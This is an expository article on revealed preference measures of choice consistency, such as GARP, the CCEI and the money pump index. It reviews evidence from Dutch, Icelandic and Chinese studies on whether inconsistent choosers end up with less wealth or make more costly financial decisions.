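# Does inconsistent choice cost people anything? Measured choice inconsistency and life outcomes

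## What counts as inconsistent choice and how it is scored

A set of choices is inconsistent, or incoherent, if no single stable preference ordering could have produced all of them. For example, someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, with nothing else changing in between, has chosen inconsistently, because no single ranking of the three drinks fits all three choices.

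Decision theorists have long argued that such a pattern should cost people money, and their standard argument is the money pump. If this person starts with a glass of juice, they will pay a little to swap it for coffee, a little more to swap the coffee for tea, and a little more again to swap the tea for juice. They end up with the juice they started with and less money, and a trader could repeat the same swaps.

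That is an argument about what could happen. Researchers have used paid experiments, supermarket receipts, insurance records and tests of judgement to study whether inconsistent choosers are in fact worse off, by how much, and whether inconsistency is the cause. Much of this work uses a few tools from the economics of consumer choice that turn a list of purchases into a consistency score.

### Revealed preference, GARP and Afriat's theorem

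Researchers can't observe a person's preference ordering directly, so they infer it from what the person chose when other options were affordable. This is called revealed preference.

Suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans. In the first week rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2, and the shopper buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. Written as pairs, the prices are (1,2) and the bundle is (2,4), so the bill is 1×2 + 2×4 = 10. The next week the prices are (2,1) and the shopper buys (4,2), again for 10. In the first week (4,2) would have cost 1×4 + 2×2 = 8, and in the second week (2,4) would have cost 2×2 + 1×4 = 8. Each week the shopper could have bought the other week's bundle for less but didn't, so each bundle is revealed preferred to the other.

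In symbols, p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p. If a person bought xₜ at prices pₜ, then xₜ is directly revealed preferred to every bundle x with pₜ·x ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and strictly so when x was strictly cheaper. If one purchase reveals a preference for A over B and another reveals a preference for B over C, then A is revealed preferred to C through a chain. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, then B was never chosen when A cost strictly less. The inequality is strict because a person may be indifferent between two bundles that cost the same. The rice-and-beans shopper violates GARP with two purchases, the fewest possible.

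Anyone who always buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford will satisfy GARP, as long as they always have some use for a little more money. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the reverse also holds. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function (a rule giving each bundle a number, higher for better) under which every purchase was the best one affordable (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). The function can also be continuous, increasing in every good, and concave. For data of this kind, utility maximisation therefore implies nothing beyond GARP.

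The proof runs through a set of inequalities. GARP holds exactly when one can find, for each purchase t, a number uₜ (how good the bundle was) and a positive number λₜ (what an extra unit of money was worth at that moment) such that for every pair of purchases s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

A computer can search for such numbers by linear programming. If it finds them, the function U(x) = minimum over t of [uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ)] explains all the purchases. For the rice-and-beans shopper, no such numbers exist. The inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, and adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is false for any positive λ₁ and λ₂.

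When goods come only in whole units, as they can in real shopping, a utility maximiser can violate GARP by being indifferent between two items and not caring how much money is left over. Dziewulski and colleagues show that this no longer happens once the leftover money can be spent on something divisible.

GARP requires a person's choices to fit a stable preference ordering, but that ordering need not be sensible. Someone who spends all their money on candles, whatever candles cost, satisfies it. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), an experiment on a large Dutch panel, states that the test "makes no assumptions about what is reasonable to maximize". Because the ordering must be stable, people can also violate GARP without making a mistake. If a guest who loves beans stayed with the shopper in the first week and left before the second, both purchases may have been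 right. *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) acknowledges that calling such households irrational is "a linguistic shortcut", since violations can also come from changing tastes or from how researchers group products into categories.

### Four scores for the same two purchases

A record of purchases either passes or fails GARP, and a single inconsistent purchase can be enough to make a long record fail. Economists have therefore built indices that measure how badly a record fails. Four of them recur in studies of how inconsistency relates to life outcomes.

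The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), also Afriat's, is based on shrinking budgets. A purchase reveals a preference only over bundles that cost at most a fraction e of what the person spent, and the CCEI is the highest e, up to 1, at which no contradictions remain. If e is 0.9, the 10 the shopper spent counts as 9, so the rejected bundle, which costs 8, is still strictly cheaper and the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, the 10 counts as 8, so the rejected bundle is no longer strictly cheaper. The contradiction disappears, and the CCEI is 0.8.

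The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of a person's purchases that can be kept without a violation. The shopper's two purchases conflict with each other, so only one can be kept and the index is 1/2.

The money pump index comes from Echenique, Lee and Shum's *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. A trader who knows the shopper's habits and has both bundles in stock could profit from the shopper's choices. In the first week, the trader sells the shopper (2,4) for 10 and buys (4,2) on the market for 8. In the second week, the trader sells the shopper (4,2) for 10 and buys (2,4) on the market for 8. The trader ends with the original stock and a profit of 4. The index is this profit as a share of the 20 the shopper spent, or 20%. For a longer cycle of purchases, it is the sum of pₜ·(xₜ − xₜ₊₁) around the loop, divided by the total spent in the loop.

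Dean and Martin (2016) proposed the minimum cost index in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*. Each revealed preference is weighted by how much cheaper the rejected bundle was than the chosen one. The index is the smallest total weight of revealed preferences whose removal breaks every cycle, divided by total spending. The shopper's cycle has two revealed preferences, each with a weight of 2, and removing either one breaks it, so the index is 2 out of 20, or 10%.

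The same two purchases fall 20%, 50%, 20% or 10% short of perfect consistency, depending on the measure. Two small changes to the example show why. In the first, the shopper buys (5,0) instead of (4,2) in the second week. The second keeps the original two purchases and adds eight more, costing 10 each, that form no cycle with any other purchase.

| Score | Original pair | Second bundle is (5,0) | Eight harmless purchases added |
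|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Houtman-Maks index | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Money pump index | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Minimum cost index | 10% | 10% | 2% |

The (5,0) case is a rescaled version of one in Echenique (2021), *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. At first-week prices (5,0) costs 5, so the first purchase now clashes with the second by 5 instead of 2. The money pump index adds up every link in the cycle, so it rises sharply. The CCEI depends only on the weakest link, as does the minimum cost index in a cycle of two, so neither changes. Echenique, Lee and Shum give a more extreme example, a cycle of three purchases in which two links hold only because the costs are exactly equal. Shrinking the budgets even slightly breaks that cycle, so the CCEI is 1, while the money pump index can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

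The eight harmless purchases make the record look less inconsistent on the Houtman-Maks and minimum cost indices, which take the whole record as their base, but they don't change the CCEI. Echenique illustrates this with two imaginary consumers. Alice acts on one preference in nine periods out of ten and on a very different one in the tenth. Bob switches between the same two preferences every period. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, though most people would call Alice far more consistent.

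More purchases allow more cycles, which have to be combined into a single money pump index. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) works through a record of three purchases that contains three separate violations, with indices of 25%, 12.5% and 20%, for a mean of about 19%. The number of possible cycles grows very quickly with the number of purchases. Twenty-five purchases allow more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone, and computing the exact mean is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the record grows. Researchers usually average over short cycles instead. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses only cycles of length two. Kader instead samples from the full set of cycles. On real grocery data, this gives results close to the short-cycle average, so the shortcut seems fairly safe there.

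The choice of index may not matter much for ranking people. In purchase records from 977 American households, Dean and Martin found rank correlations of at least 0.80 between every pair of measures they compared. The choice of units may matter more. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, report that the correlation between a consistency score and traits such as education or income can change sign when the score is in dollars instead of percentages of spending. This problem is milder in experimental data, but it makes it harder to say which groups choose worse.

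### When the bundles are gambles

Most of the experiments replace rice and beans with money in two accounts. The subject divides a budget between the accounts, a computer picks one of them with equal chance, and the subject receives the money in it. An account's price is how much of the budget it takes to put one unit of money in it.

The running example can also be read as a choice between gambles. At prices (1,2), the person chose (2,4), an even chance of receiving 2 or 4. They could have afforded (4,3), an even chance of 4 or 3, which also costs 10 (1×4 + 2×3). One gamble first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as high a chance of receiving that amount or more, and a higher chance for some amount. Both gambles always pay at least 2, and both give a half chance of at least 4. But (4,3) always pays at least 3, while (2,4) does so only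 half the time. So (4,3) dominates (2,4), and nobody who likes money has a reason to pick (2,4), whatever their attitude to risk.

When the options are gambles, each choice is a mistake by itself, whereas the grocery purchases were inconsistent only in combination. The gambles (2,4) and (4,2) are the same, an even chance of 2 or 4, so the person twice paid 10 for a gamble that was available for 8.

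GARP does not detect dominated choices, because it does not take the odds into account. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a person facing prices (2,1) takes (1,0) when (0,2) costs the same. With only one choice, there is no other choice to contradict, so GARP holds even though the choice is dominated. The same can happen with any number of choices. Suppose a person always puts everything into the first account, which is always the more expensive one. With 10 to spend at prices (2,1), they take (5,0) when they could have had (0,10). At prices (5,1), they take (2,0) when they could again have had (0,10). A utility function that counts only the first account explains all of these choices, so the CCEI is 1 even though every choice is dominated.

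Choi and colleagues found that only 29 of their 1,182 subjects almost always put everything into the same account, but milder versions of this behavior are common. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) reanalyzed three large experiments of this type and found that, on average, subjects put more into the more expensive account in 24 to 34% of their choices. Fewer than one subject in ten never did so. The average was about the same among subjects with a CCEI of exactly 1, so a perfect consistency score was almost no guide to whether a subject avoided dominated gambles.

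Choi and colleagues fix this problem by adding the mirror image of each subject's choices to the real ones and scoring the combined record. Since the accounts are equally likely, someone who cares only about their chances of winning each amount should be willing to make the mirror image of any choice they made. For example, someone who takes (2,4) at prices (1,2) should be willing to take (4,2) at prices (2,1). These are the two choices in the running example. A person who had made only the first would pass GARP trivially, but adding its mirror image would lower their score to 0.8. In the Dutch data, the average CCEI falls from 0.881 to 0.733 under this stricter test.

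### What random choice would score

A score of 0.881 is hard to interpret without knowing how much inconsistency the budgets could have revealed. If income rises so much between two purchases that the later budget contains everything in the earlier one, no pair of choices can violate GARP, so a perfect score is guaranteed.

The usual remedy goes back to Stephen Bronars, who in 1987 proposed comparing people with a simulated chooser who picks at random from each budget line. The share of random choosers who violate GARP is the Bronars power of the test. For the rice-and-beans budgets, it can be calculated by hand. Bundles costing 10 at prices (1,2) contain between 0 and 10 kilos of rice, and those with at most 3⅓ kilos would also be affordable at (2,1). These bundles make up a third of the line, and by symmetry the same holds for the other week. A random chooser violates GARP only by landing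 in that third both times, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Eight in nine random choosers would pass, so passing on these two budgets is little evidence of consistency, though failing is at least mildly informative.

Experiments detect inconsistency far better because they use many budgets that cross one another. Choi and colleagues report in their online appendix that, with 25 randomly drawn budget lines, all 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP, a power of one. The simulated choosers' average CCEI was 0.659, against 0.881 for the Dutch subjects. More than half of the Dutch subjects scored above 0.925, compared with only about one in twenty simulated choosers. The Dutch subjects were clearly not choosing at random, but most were not perfectly consistent either, since only 23% had no violations. The economist Hal Varian had suggested a threshold of 0.95, which 45%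 cleared.

Shopping data can make households look much more consistent than they are. Using an early version of the minimum cost index, Dean and Martin calculated that deleting revealed preferences worth 0.16% of an average household's spending would make its record consistent. Random choice on the same budgets would have scored 0.45%, so the households did only modestly better than chance. For this reason, Dean and Martin also report each score as a distance from the random average.

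Random choice is an easy benchmark to beat, so Choi and colleagues also simulated subjects who have a definite utility function but make errors, with errors that lose more utility being less likely. Changing a single parameter moves these simulated subjects from random choice towards perfect maximisation, which gives a scale on which to place the real subjects.

### Three meanings of "cost"

Researchers who write about the cost of inconsistency can mean waste calculated with an index, money that someone demonstrably missed out on, or a worse life outcome such as lower wealth.

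Computed waste is the easiest score to misread. Echenique found at least 70 empirical papers that use the CCEI and says most interpret it as a measure of wasted money, so that a score of 0.8 would mean the shopper wasted 20% of theirs. He objects that waste makes sense only relative to something the person could have had for less. If no utility function fits the choices, it is hard to say what that something was.

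Polisson and Quah (2024) give the exact meaning of this score in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. The shopper overspent by no more than about 20% on either purchase under at least one well-behaved utility function, and by about 20% or more on at least one purchase under every such function. So 20% is an upper bound on the waste in each budget, assuming the shopper's real preferences are the ones that imply the least waste. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experimental study, correctly includes "up to" when describing the score.

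The figure changes without that assumption. If the shopper values a kilo of beans at twice a kilo of rice, the first purchase was as good as any, but the second was a mistake. (0,4) would have been just as satisfying as (4,2) and cost 4 instead of 10, so 60% of the money spent on that purchase was wasted. If a guest's visit explains the difference between the weeks, nothing was wasted.

The money pump index has a clearer monetary meaning, but its trader is, in the words of Echenique and colleagues, "a fictional character". Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove that the most this trader could extract from a person's whole record equals the least the person can have overpaid, provided the person's satisfaction simply adds up from one period to the next. For the shopper, both figures are 4. This condition matters, as Polisson and Quah show with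 a household that eats more during a festival, when food is expensive, and less in ordinary weeks, when it is cheap. Swapping the two would save money, but no sensible household would want to. No one has observed a loss in any of these calculations. Whether a trader can run a money pump on real people is a separate question for arbitrage experiments.

Money left on the table is a different kind of cost, because the researcher can identify the better option. Paying 10 for a gamble that was on offer for 8 is a loss whatever the person's tastes. Choi and colleagues cite credit records in which some borrowers made strictly dominated choices, and they call such mistakes indisputable. They also note that records like these cover only one retailer, a few credit cards or one form of saving, and that researchers cannot tell from them whether a mistake was a lapse by a generally careful person. This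 kind of cost and computed waste do not always occur together. The person who always chooses the more expensive account loses out every time but has a computed waste of zero, while the shopper with the guest has lost nothing despite a computed waste of 20%.

If asked whether inconsistent choice harms people, most people would think of worse life outcomes, but researchers can only correlate these with consistency scores. Choi and colleagues report that more consistent subjects live in wealthier households. The difference in wealth can't be calculated from the scores, and schooling, age or general ability could affect both.

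## Consistent choosers and household wealth in the Netherlands

The evidence that consistent choosers are wealthier comes mainly from a Dutch experiment by Choi and colleagues, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014. They ran it on the CentERpanel, an online panel of more than 2,000 households that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Panel members also report each year what they own and owe, so the researchers could compare each participant's 25 small choices in the experiment with their household's finances.

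Subjects divided points between the two accounts in 25 rounds. No account could hold more than 100 points, and each point was worth €0.25. At the end, the computer picked one round and one account and paid out the points in it, so nobody could earn more than €25. Subjects didn't learn their winnings until then, so they couldn't react to good or bad luck along the way.

### Who scored higher

The Dutch participants had an average CCEI of 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged higher, at 0.954, in an earlier laboratory version, even though its 50 budget lines gave them more chances to make inconsistent choices.

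In the Dutch sample, people from households with less than €2,500 a month scored 3.3 points lower for consistency (on a scale of 0 to 100) than those from households with €5,000 or more. The least educated scored 2.6 points lower than the most educated, women 2.4 points lower than men, and people aged 65 or over 5.1 points lower than those under 35. Each of these estimates holds the other characteristics constant. Together with occupation and family situation, these characteristics account for only about 7% of the variation in scores, so people differ far more within these groups than between them.

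Some of the gaps depend on which score is used. With the stricter mirror-image CCEI, which also detects choices of dominated gambles, the age gap grows to 8.1 points and the education gap to 6.0. The gaps by sex and income shrink to 1.1 and 1.7 points, and neither differs reliably from zero.

Of the people invited, 1,182 finished, 190 quit partway and 968 never logged in. Nearly half of those who quit were 65 or over, compared with a fifth of those who finished. Choi and colleagues applied a standard correction for this self-selection and got almost the same group differences.

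### The wealth regression

For each household, the researchers used the score of the member most involved in its finances. They defined wealth as what the household owned, including savings, shares, real estate and businesses but not pensions, minus what it owed, including mortgages and other loans. They averaged this over 2008 and 2009. The 703 households with both a score and a wealth figure had an average wealth of €164,130 and a median of €93,000.

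The main regression uses 517 of these households. Choi and colleagues dropped 54 with negative or missing income and 74 with negative wealth, which has no logarithm. They also dropped 49 whose financial decision-maker was under 35, since young households often have good reasons to borrow. Finally, they dropped seven with extreme values and two with no education data.

The regression predicts the logarithm of wealth from the CCEI, household income, family situation, and the respondent's sex, age, education and occupation. The coefficient on the CCEI is 1.35, and one standard deviation of the CCEI is about 0.13, so a household whose respondent scores one standard deviation higher has about 18% more wealth (1.35 × 0.13 ≈ 0.18). The p-value is 0.017, so if there were no link, only 1.7% of samples would give an estimate this far from zero. The size of the link is much less certain. The coefficient's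 standard error is 0.57, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 33% more wealth for each standard deviation.

When the researchers put the younger households back in, the figure fell to 15% (p = 0.038). It rose to about 19% with extra controls for preferences, which is why Choi and colleagues give a range of 15–19% in their abstract.

They also ran the regression in euros, which let them include households with negative wealth. An increase of one standard deviation in the CCEI is then associated with about €13,500 more wealth (p = 0.054), only about 8% of the average wealth of the 703 households. The two results are compatible because, in a regression on logarithms, the step from €1,000 to €2,000 counts as much as the step from €100,000 to €200,000. The 18% therefore doesn't mean 18% of the average household's wealth.

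### How much is 18%?

If two households invest the same sum for 40 years, one will end up with 18% more if its annual return is about 0.4 percentage points higher (1.18^(1/40) ≈ 1.004). If they instead pay in the same amount every year and one earns 3%, the other needs about 3.7% to end up with 18% more. Different saving rates alone could also produce the gap, since at equal returns a household that saves 11.8% of its income will end up with 18% more than one that saves 10%.

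So a slightly cheaper mortgage or a slightly better savings account, kept for decades, would be enough to produce the difference in wealth. These are much smaller losses than those from a money pump, which could take an indefinite amount of money from someone with intransitive preferences. Choi and colleagues cite that possibility as part of the justification for their test. About three quarters of their subjects violated GARP, but nothing in the wealth data suggests that anyone was exploiting them in this way.

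The link is not small compared with other predictors of wealth, though. In the same regression, one standard deviation more consistency goes with as much extra wealth as about a third more income. But the score is a poor guide to any single household's wealth, because it accounts for only about 1% of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained.

### What the controls did

Consistent people might be wealthier for reasons unrelated to their consistency. Choi and colleagues can't control for everything, so they add variables that should be related to the missing ones and check whether the coefficient on the CCEI changes. If unmeasured differences in, say, lifetime income explained the link between consistency and wealth, adding more information about income should weaken it.

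| Control | Households | CCEI coefficient without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income in 2004 and 2006 | 449 | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| Education | 517 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| Risk attitude in the experiment | 517 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 517 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Expected longevity | 414 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 517 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Tremble parameter | 326 | 1.40 | 1.27 |
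| CCEI with mirror-image choices | 517 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

A single year's income is a rough guide to a household's lifetime earnings, but adding two earlier years of income barely changed the coefficient. Education is another stand-in for lifetime income, and leaving it out raised the coefficient only from 1.35 to 1.44.

The researchers measured risk attitude by the share of points a subject put into the cheaper account, since people who mind risk less put more there. Subjects who took more risk had slightly less wealth, but the estimate was too imprecise to mean much. Survey questions about investment risk predicted wealth no better. The researchers measured conscientiousness with ten statements such as "I do chores right away". A one standard deviation increase in conscientiousness was associated with about 9% more wealth, but this estimate was also imprecise, and controlling for conscientiousness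 did not change the CCEI coefficient. Subjects also rated their chance of living to 80, which could affect how much they save, but this rating hardly predicted wealth.

Adding scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test to the regression made more of a difference, reducing the CCEI coefficient by 13%. The test has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Each additional correct answer on the test was associated with about 12% more wealth (p = 0.094).

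The tremble parameter comes from an earlier experiment on the same panel, in which von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström estimated how often each person chose at random instead of following their preferences. A tremble parameter one standard deviation lower was associated with 17% more wealth (p = 0.057), about the same difference as for the CCEI. With both measures in the regression, the coefficient on the CCEI fell by 9% and its p-value rose to 0.083. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.18, even though both capture erratic choice in the same people.

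The stricter CCEI, which includes mirror-image choices, did not predict wealth once the regression included the ordinary CCEI. This is a little surprising, since taking a dominated gamble is a clearer mistake than violating GARP. Choi and colleagues suggest that the stricter score is a noisier measure of the same ability.

### Did consistency cause the wealth?

Choi and colleagues conclude that their experiment captures a decision-making ability that "influences important real-world outcomes". Their main argument is that the coefficient on consistency barely changes when they add controls. The strength of that argument depends on the controls, because adding a variable that predicts neither wealth nor consistency can't change the coefficient, even if the regression omits other variables that matter. Risk attitude, conscientiousness and expected longevity were mostly of this kind, since the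 regression explained about the same share of the variation in wealth with or without them. The tremble parameter and the reflection test did predict wealth, and both weakened the link between consistency and wealth.

Which households were in the sample also affected the estimate more than most of the controls did. Restricting the sample to the 449 households with older income data raised the coefficient from 1.35 to 1.93, while adding the older income itself as a control lowered it by only about 0.04. With so few households, the estimate's stability from one column to the next is weak evidence that it is close to the truth.

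General ability is the most obvious rival explanation, and the controls for it are weak. Only 467 of the 1,182 subjects had taken the reflection test, and Choi and colleagues gave everyone else the average score. The panel had also tried a short version of Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test, but they left it out because the answers hardly varied between people.

Even a full set of test scores might not have settled the matter. If only general ability affected wealth, consistency would still look like an independent cause, because the reflection test's three questions measure ability poorly. For example, if the CCEI had a correlation of 0.39 with ability and the reflection test one of 0.5, with unrelated errors, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.39 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19, which is what Choi and colleagues found. In a regression with both scores, the CCEI would then keep (1 − 0.5²)/(1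 − 0.19²), or about 78%, of its original coefficient. It kept 87% in the Dutch data, so the result is compatible with ability explaining the whole link.

The CCEI is also noisy. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found low reliability for scores of this type across eight datasets. Noise in a score normally pulls its coefficient towards zero, so the link between wealth and a person's lasting consistency could be stronger than 18%, though that does not help separate consistency from ability.

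Wealth could also make people more consistent. Someone who inherits a portfolio of shares gets practice in dividing money between risky assets, which is what participants do in the experiment. None of the controls accounts for this possibility, and none measures inheritances or parents' wealth. Ruling it out would require consistency scores from before people became wealthy.

The self-reported wealth figures are another problem. Random errors would only make the estimate less precise, but errors due to carelessness may bias it. Someone who clicks through 25 budget lines without much thought may also forget to list a savings account, and would then appear both inconsistent and poorer than they are. On the other hand, the analysis leaves out the 74 households with negative wealth, which may include some of the people whom bad decisions have hurt most.

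Choi and colleagues also looked for decisions that might have made consistent choosers wealthier. The clearest link was with housing. A CCEI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 4.7 percentage point higher chance of owning a home, in a sample where about 69% owned one, and with a 4.3 percentage point larger share of wealth in housing. There was weaker evidence that consistent choosers kept less of their wealth in checking and savings accounts, and no clear link between consistency and owning shares.

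Buying a home was often a good decision in the Netherlands, because the tax system favoured it heavily. Owners could deduct their mortgage interest, and the tax office counted only 0.55% of a home's value as income, compared with 4% for other assets. An 18% gap requires only a small yearly difference sustained over many years, which these tax advantages could easily produce. But people with a steady job or help from their parents also find it easier to buy, so home ownership could just as well reflect advantages that the regression doesn't account for.

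### Bank records from Iceland

As of late 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the wealth result by running a similar experiment on a new sample and measuring total household wealth. Choi and colleagues have made their data and code public, so others can recheck the Dutch estimate, but rechecking it can't show whether it holds elsewhere. The closest follow-ups are two Icelandic studies that use bank records instead of self-reports but don't measure total wealth.

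In *Misfortune and Mistake*, Carvalho, Olafsson and Silverman (2019) studied payday loans, which are small, short-term and extremely expensive. One Icelandic lender charged an annual rate of about 3,450% on a 30-day loan, compared with about 12% for an ordinary overdraft. The researchers recruited 1,701 users of an app that collects people's bank and credit card data to make paid choices about risk, ambiguity and the timing of payments. They combined GARP violations and dominated choices from these tasks into an index of decision-making ability.

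In the published version of *Misfortune and Mistake* (2024), the lowest-scoring fifth of participants received 45% of the money lent in payday loans. The figure was 53% in a January 2020 draft. Only about 5% of participants had taken a payday loan, so a few heavy borrowers can change these shares considerably.

The draft also shows how much informative controls can matter. With income, schooling, age and sex held constant, a person ten percentiles higher in decision-making ability took 0.21 fewer loans over six years, against an average of 0.94. Adding usual liquidity (available money and unused credit) as a control reduced the difference to 0.16, and adding patience and risk aversion reduced it to 0.12 (p = 0.052). The link therefore shrank by over 40%, while the Dutch coefficient barely changed. But part of that drop may be overcorrection, since, as Carvalho and colleagues point out, people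 can be short of cash because of earlier mistakes, including earlier payday loans.

Low ability also mattered mainly for people who were short of cash. In the more liquid half of the sample, almost nobody took payday loans, whatever their score. In the less liquid half, people with below-median ability took three times as many as the others in that half. If poor decisions explain this difference, having liquid savings protects people from at least this consequence.

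Even so, taking a payday loan isn't always a mistake. The day before borrowing, the median borrower had only $244 available from cheaper sources (savings, overdraft and credit card combined). A quarter had more than $1,149, so some people paid more than they had to, but for many the payday loan may have been the only loan they could get.

Carvalho and colleagues ran a cleaner test using the fees that Icelandic banks charge when someone tries to pay by debit card beyond their overdraft limit. The bank refuses the payment and still charges the fee, so the attempt is a dominated choice. A person ten percentiles lower in ability incurred 0.22 to 0.26 more of these fees, against an average of 2.43. Unusual tastes can't explain that difference, though forgetfulness or weak numeracy could explain both the fees and the low scores. More than a quarter of participants paid such a fee at least once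 in 74 months, but those who did paid only about $79 in total.

The researchers also tested whether being short of money makes people choose worse, which would be a form of reverse causation. They compared participants who happened to take the survey at a time of the month when they usually had little money with those who took it when they usually had more. The first group scored slightly higher, if anything. This counts against an effect of day-to-day cash shortages, but the comparison doesn't test how years of poverty or wealth affect a person's choices.

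The payday loan result, unlike the wealth result, has a parallel in another country. In an American panel of 2,954 people who took a similar experiment, those ten percentiles higher in decision-making ability were 0.42 percentage points less likely to have had a payday loan in the past year, after controls. The Icelandic figure was 0.41 percentage points over six years. About 5% of each sample had taken a payday loan.

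In the other Icelandic study, *The Alignment of Household Preferences and Financial Decisions Leading up to Retirement*, Carvalho, Olafsson and Silverman (2022) gave 668 couples 15 problems like the Dutch ones and linked their scores to records from the country's second-largest bank. Icelandic banks don't offer joint accounts, so the researchers could see each partner's finances separately.

Decision-making ability did not predict how much people spent, but it slightly predicted their liquidity, even among people with the same income. People at the top of the ability ranking were on average about six percentiles higher in the liquidity ranking than people at the bottom. Ability alone explained 0.4% of the variation in liquidity. A couple's average ability also predicted liquidity, but the difference in ability between partners did not.

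If consistent people don't spend less at a given income, any extra wealth they have should come from better returns, lower fees or a good house purchase. That would fit the Dutch housing result. But the spending measure may be too coarse to show whether they spend less. A household that saves 11.8% of its income instead of 10% spends only 2% less. For the average person in the sample, that is about 18,000 krónur a month, compared with a standard deviation of about 650,000 krónur in individual spending.

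The liquidity result also only partly matches the Dutch one. Consistent choosers in the Netherlands seemed to keep a smaller share of their wealth in bank accounts, so one would not obviously predict that they have more ready money. The Icelandic regressions also leave out education and cognitive ability. In those regressions, people who called themselves patient spent more and had less money available, which is odd and a reason for caution. Carvalho and colleagues call their findings initial.

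### Students in richer and poorer countries

If consistency greatly affected wealth, one might expect people in rich countries to be much more consistent than people in poor ones. Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues (2023), in *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites*, compared elite students in the United States and Africa on paid choices under risk. The American students were substantially more consistent, although most students in both groups made choices that roughly fit a utility function. The gap in consistency was much smaller than the gap on a standard test of cognitive ability.

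*Is there a development gap in rationality?* (2014), an earlier working paper on this comparison, reported very small or no significant differences in consistency between students at a top American university and at the University of Dar es Salaam in Tanzania. So even the size of the gap is not settled. We also can't learn much from top students about the rest of the two countries' populations, whose schooling differs far more.

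The comparison suggests that consistency and cognitive test scores do not always go together, which would make it harder to treat the CCEI as just another intelligence test. But Cappelen and colleagues paid students for their choices and not for their answers on the cognitive test. If the American students were more used to trying hard on unpaid tests, that alone could have widened the gap in test scores.

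## Inconsistency in supermarket purchases

The Dutch wealth result is based on 25 artificial choices about money in two accounts. If those choices reflect a lasting ability that makes people richer, the same ability should affect ordinary decisions, such as what to buy for dinner. Chen and colleagues tested this by scoring the consistency of the same people's choices in an experiment and in a supermarket.

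### The same people in two settings

The researchers worked with a retail chain that has more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. Its membership records contained 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020, and 1,055 of them came to a nearby store to take part. Each made 22 choices much like the Dutch ones, except that everyone faced the same budgets and chose among 11 ways to divide the money. The researchers paid one participant in ten according to their choices.

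For the supermarket score, the researchers treated each month's shopping as a single purchase of two goods, meat and vegetables, at that month's average price per kilo for each. This gave 24 purchases per person.

The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other. The rank correlation was insignificant for all four indices (p > 0.1), which in a sample of this size means it was smaller than about 0.05.

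People might be good at different things, so the researchers gave another 302 customers three tasks: the risk task, a sharing task (dividing money with a stranger) and a food task (spending 50 yuan on ham and tomatoes). The correlation between scores was 0.41 for risk and sharing, 0.31 for risk and food, and 0.25 for sharing and food. Correlations within the supermarket data were weaker. Scores from one pair of food categories (such as snacks and meat) had correlations of 0.17, −0.05 and 0.10 with scores from another pair, and scores from two years of shopping had correlations of 0.11 to 0.19 with scores from two other years.

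These last figures suggest that noise could explain the lack of a link between the supermarket and experimental scores. If a person's supermarket score over two years barely predicts their score over another two, it can't predict anything else very well either. Suppose the supermarket score has a reliability of 0.15 and the experimental score 0.4. Even if both measured the same ability, their correlation would be only √(0.15 × 0.4), or about 0.24. The actual correlation was well below that, so the two scores probably don't measure the same thing, but noise could still hide a weak relationship between them.

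Noise in the supermarket scores doesn't seem to fully explain why they were unrelated to the scores from the experiment. When the researchers added assumptions about preferences, for example that someone with a bigger budget buys proportionally more of everything, the supermarket scores agreed much better across categories and years but were still unrelated to the experimental scores.

Despite the similar averages, people also chose very differently in the two settings. The researchers shuffled each person's budget shares across their own budgets thousands of times and checked whether the real record scored higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the experiment, 77% of people passed this test, but only 23% passed with their supermarket purchases. Those who passed in the experiment were no more likely than others to pass with their purchases. For most customers, a score of around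 0.95 is therefore little evidence that they were responding to prices in any consistent way.

High scores in the supermarket and in the experiment were associated with different traits. Customers who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, and ten extra shopping days a month were associated with a CCEI about 0.024 higher. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that people learn from experience, but frequent shoppers also have steadier monthly averages because one odd purchase affects them less. Scores on a seven-question reasoning test predicted how well people avoided dominated gambles in the experiment, but predicted neither CCEI. Income and education also predicted neither CCEI, in contrast to the Dutch results.

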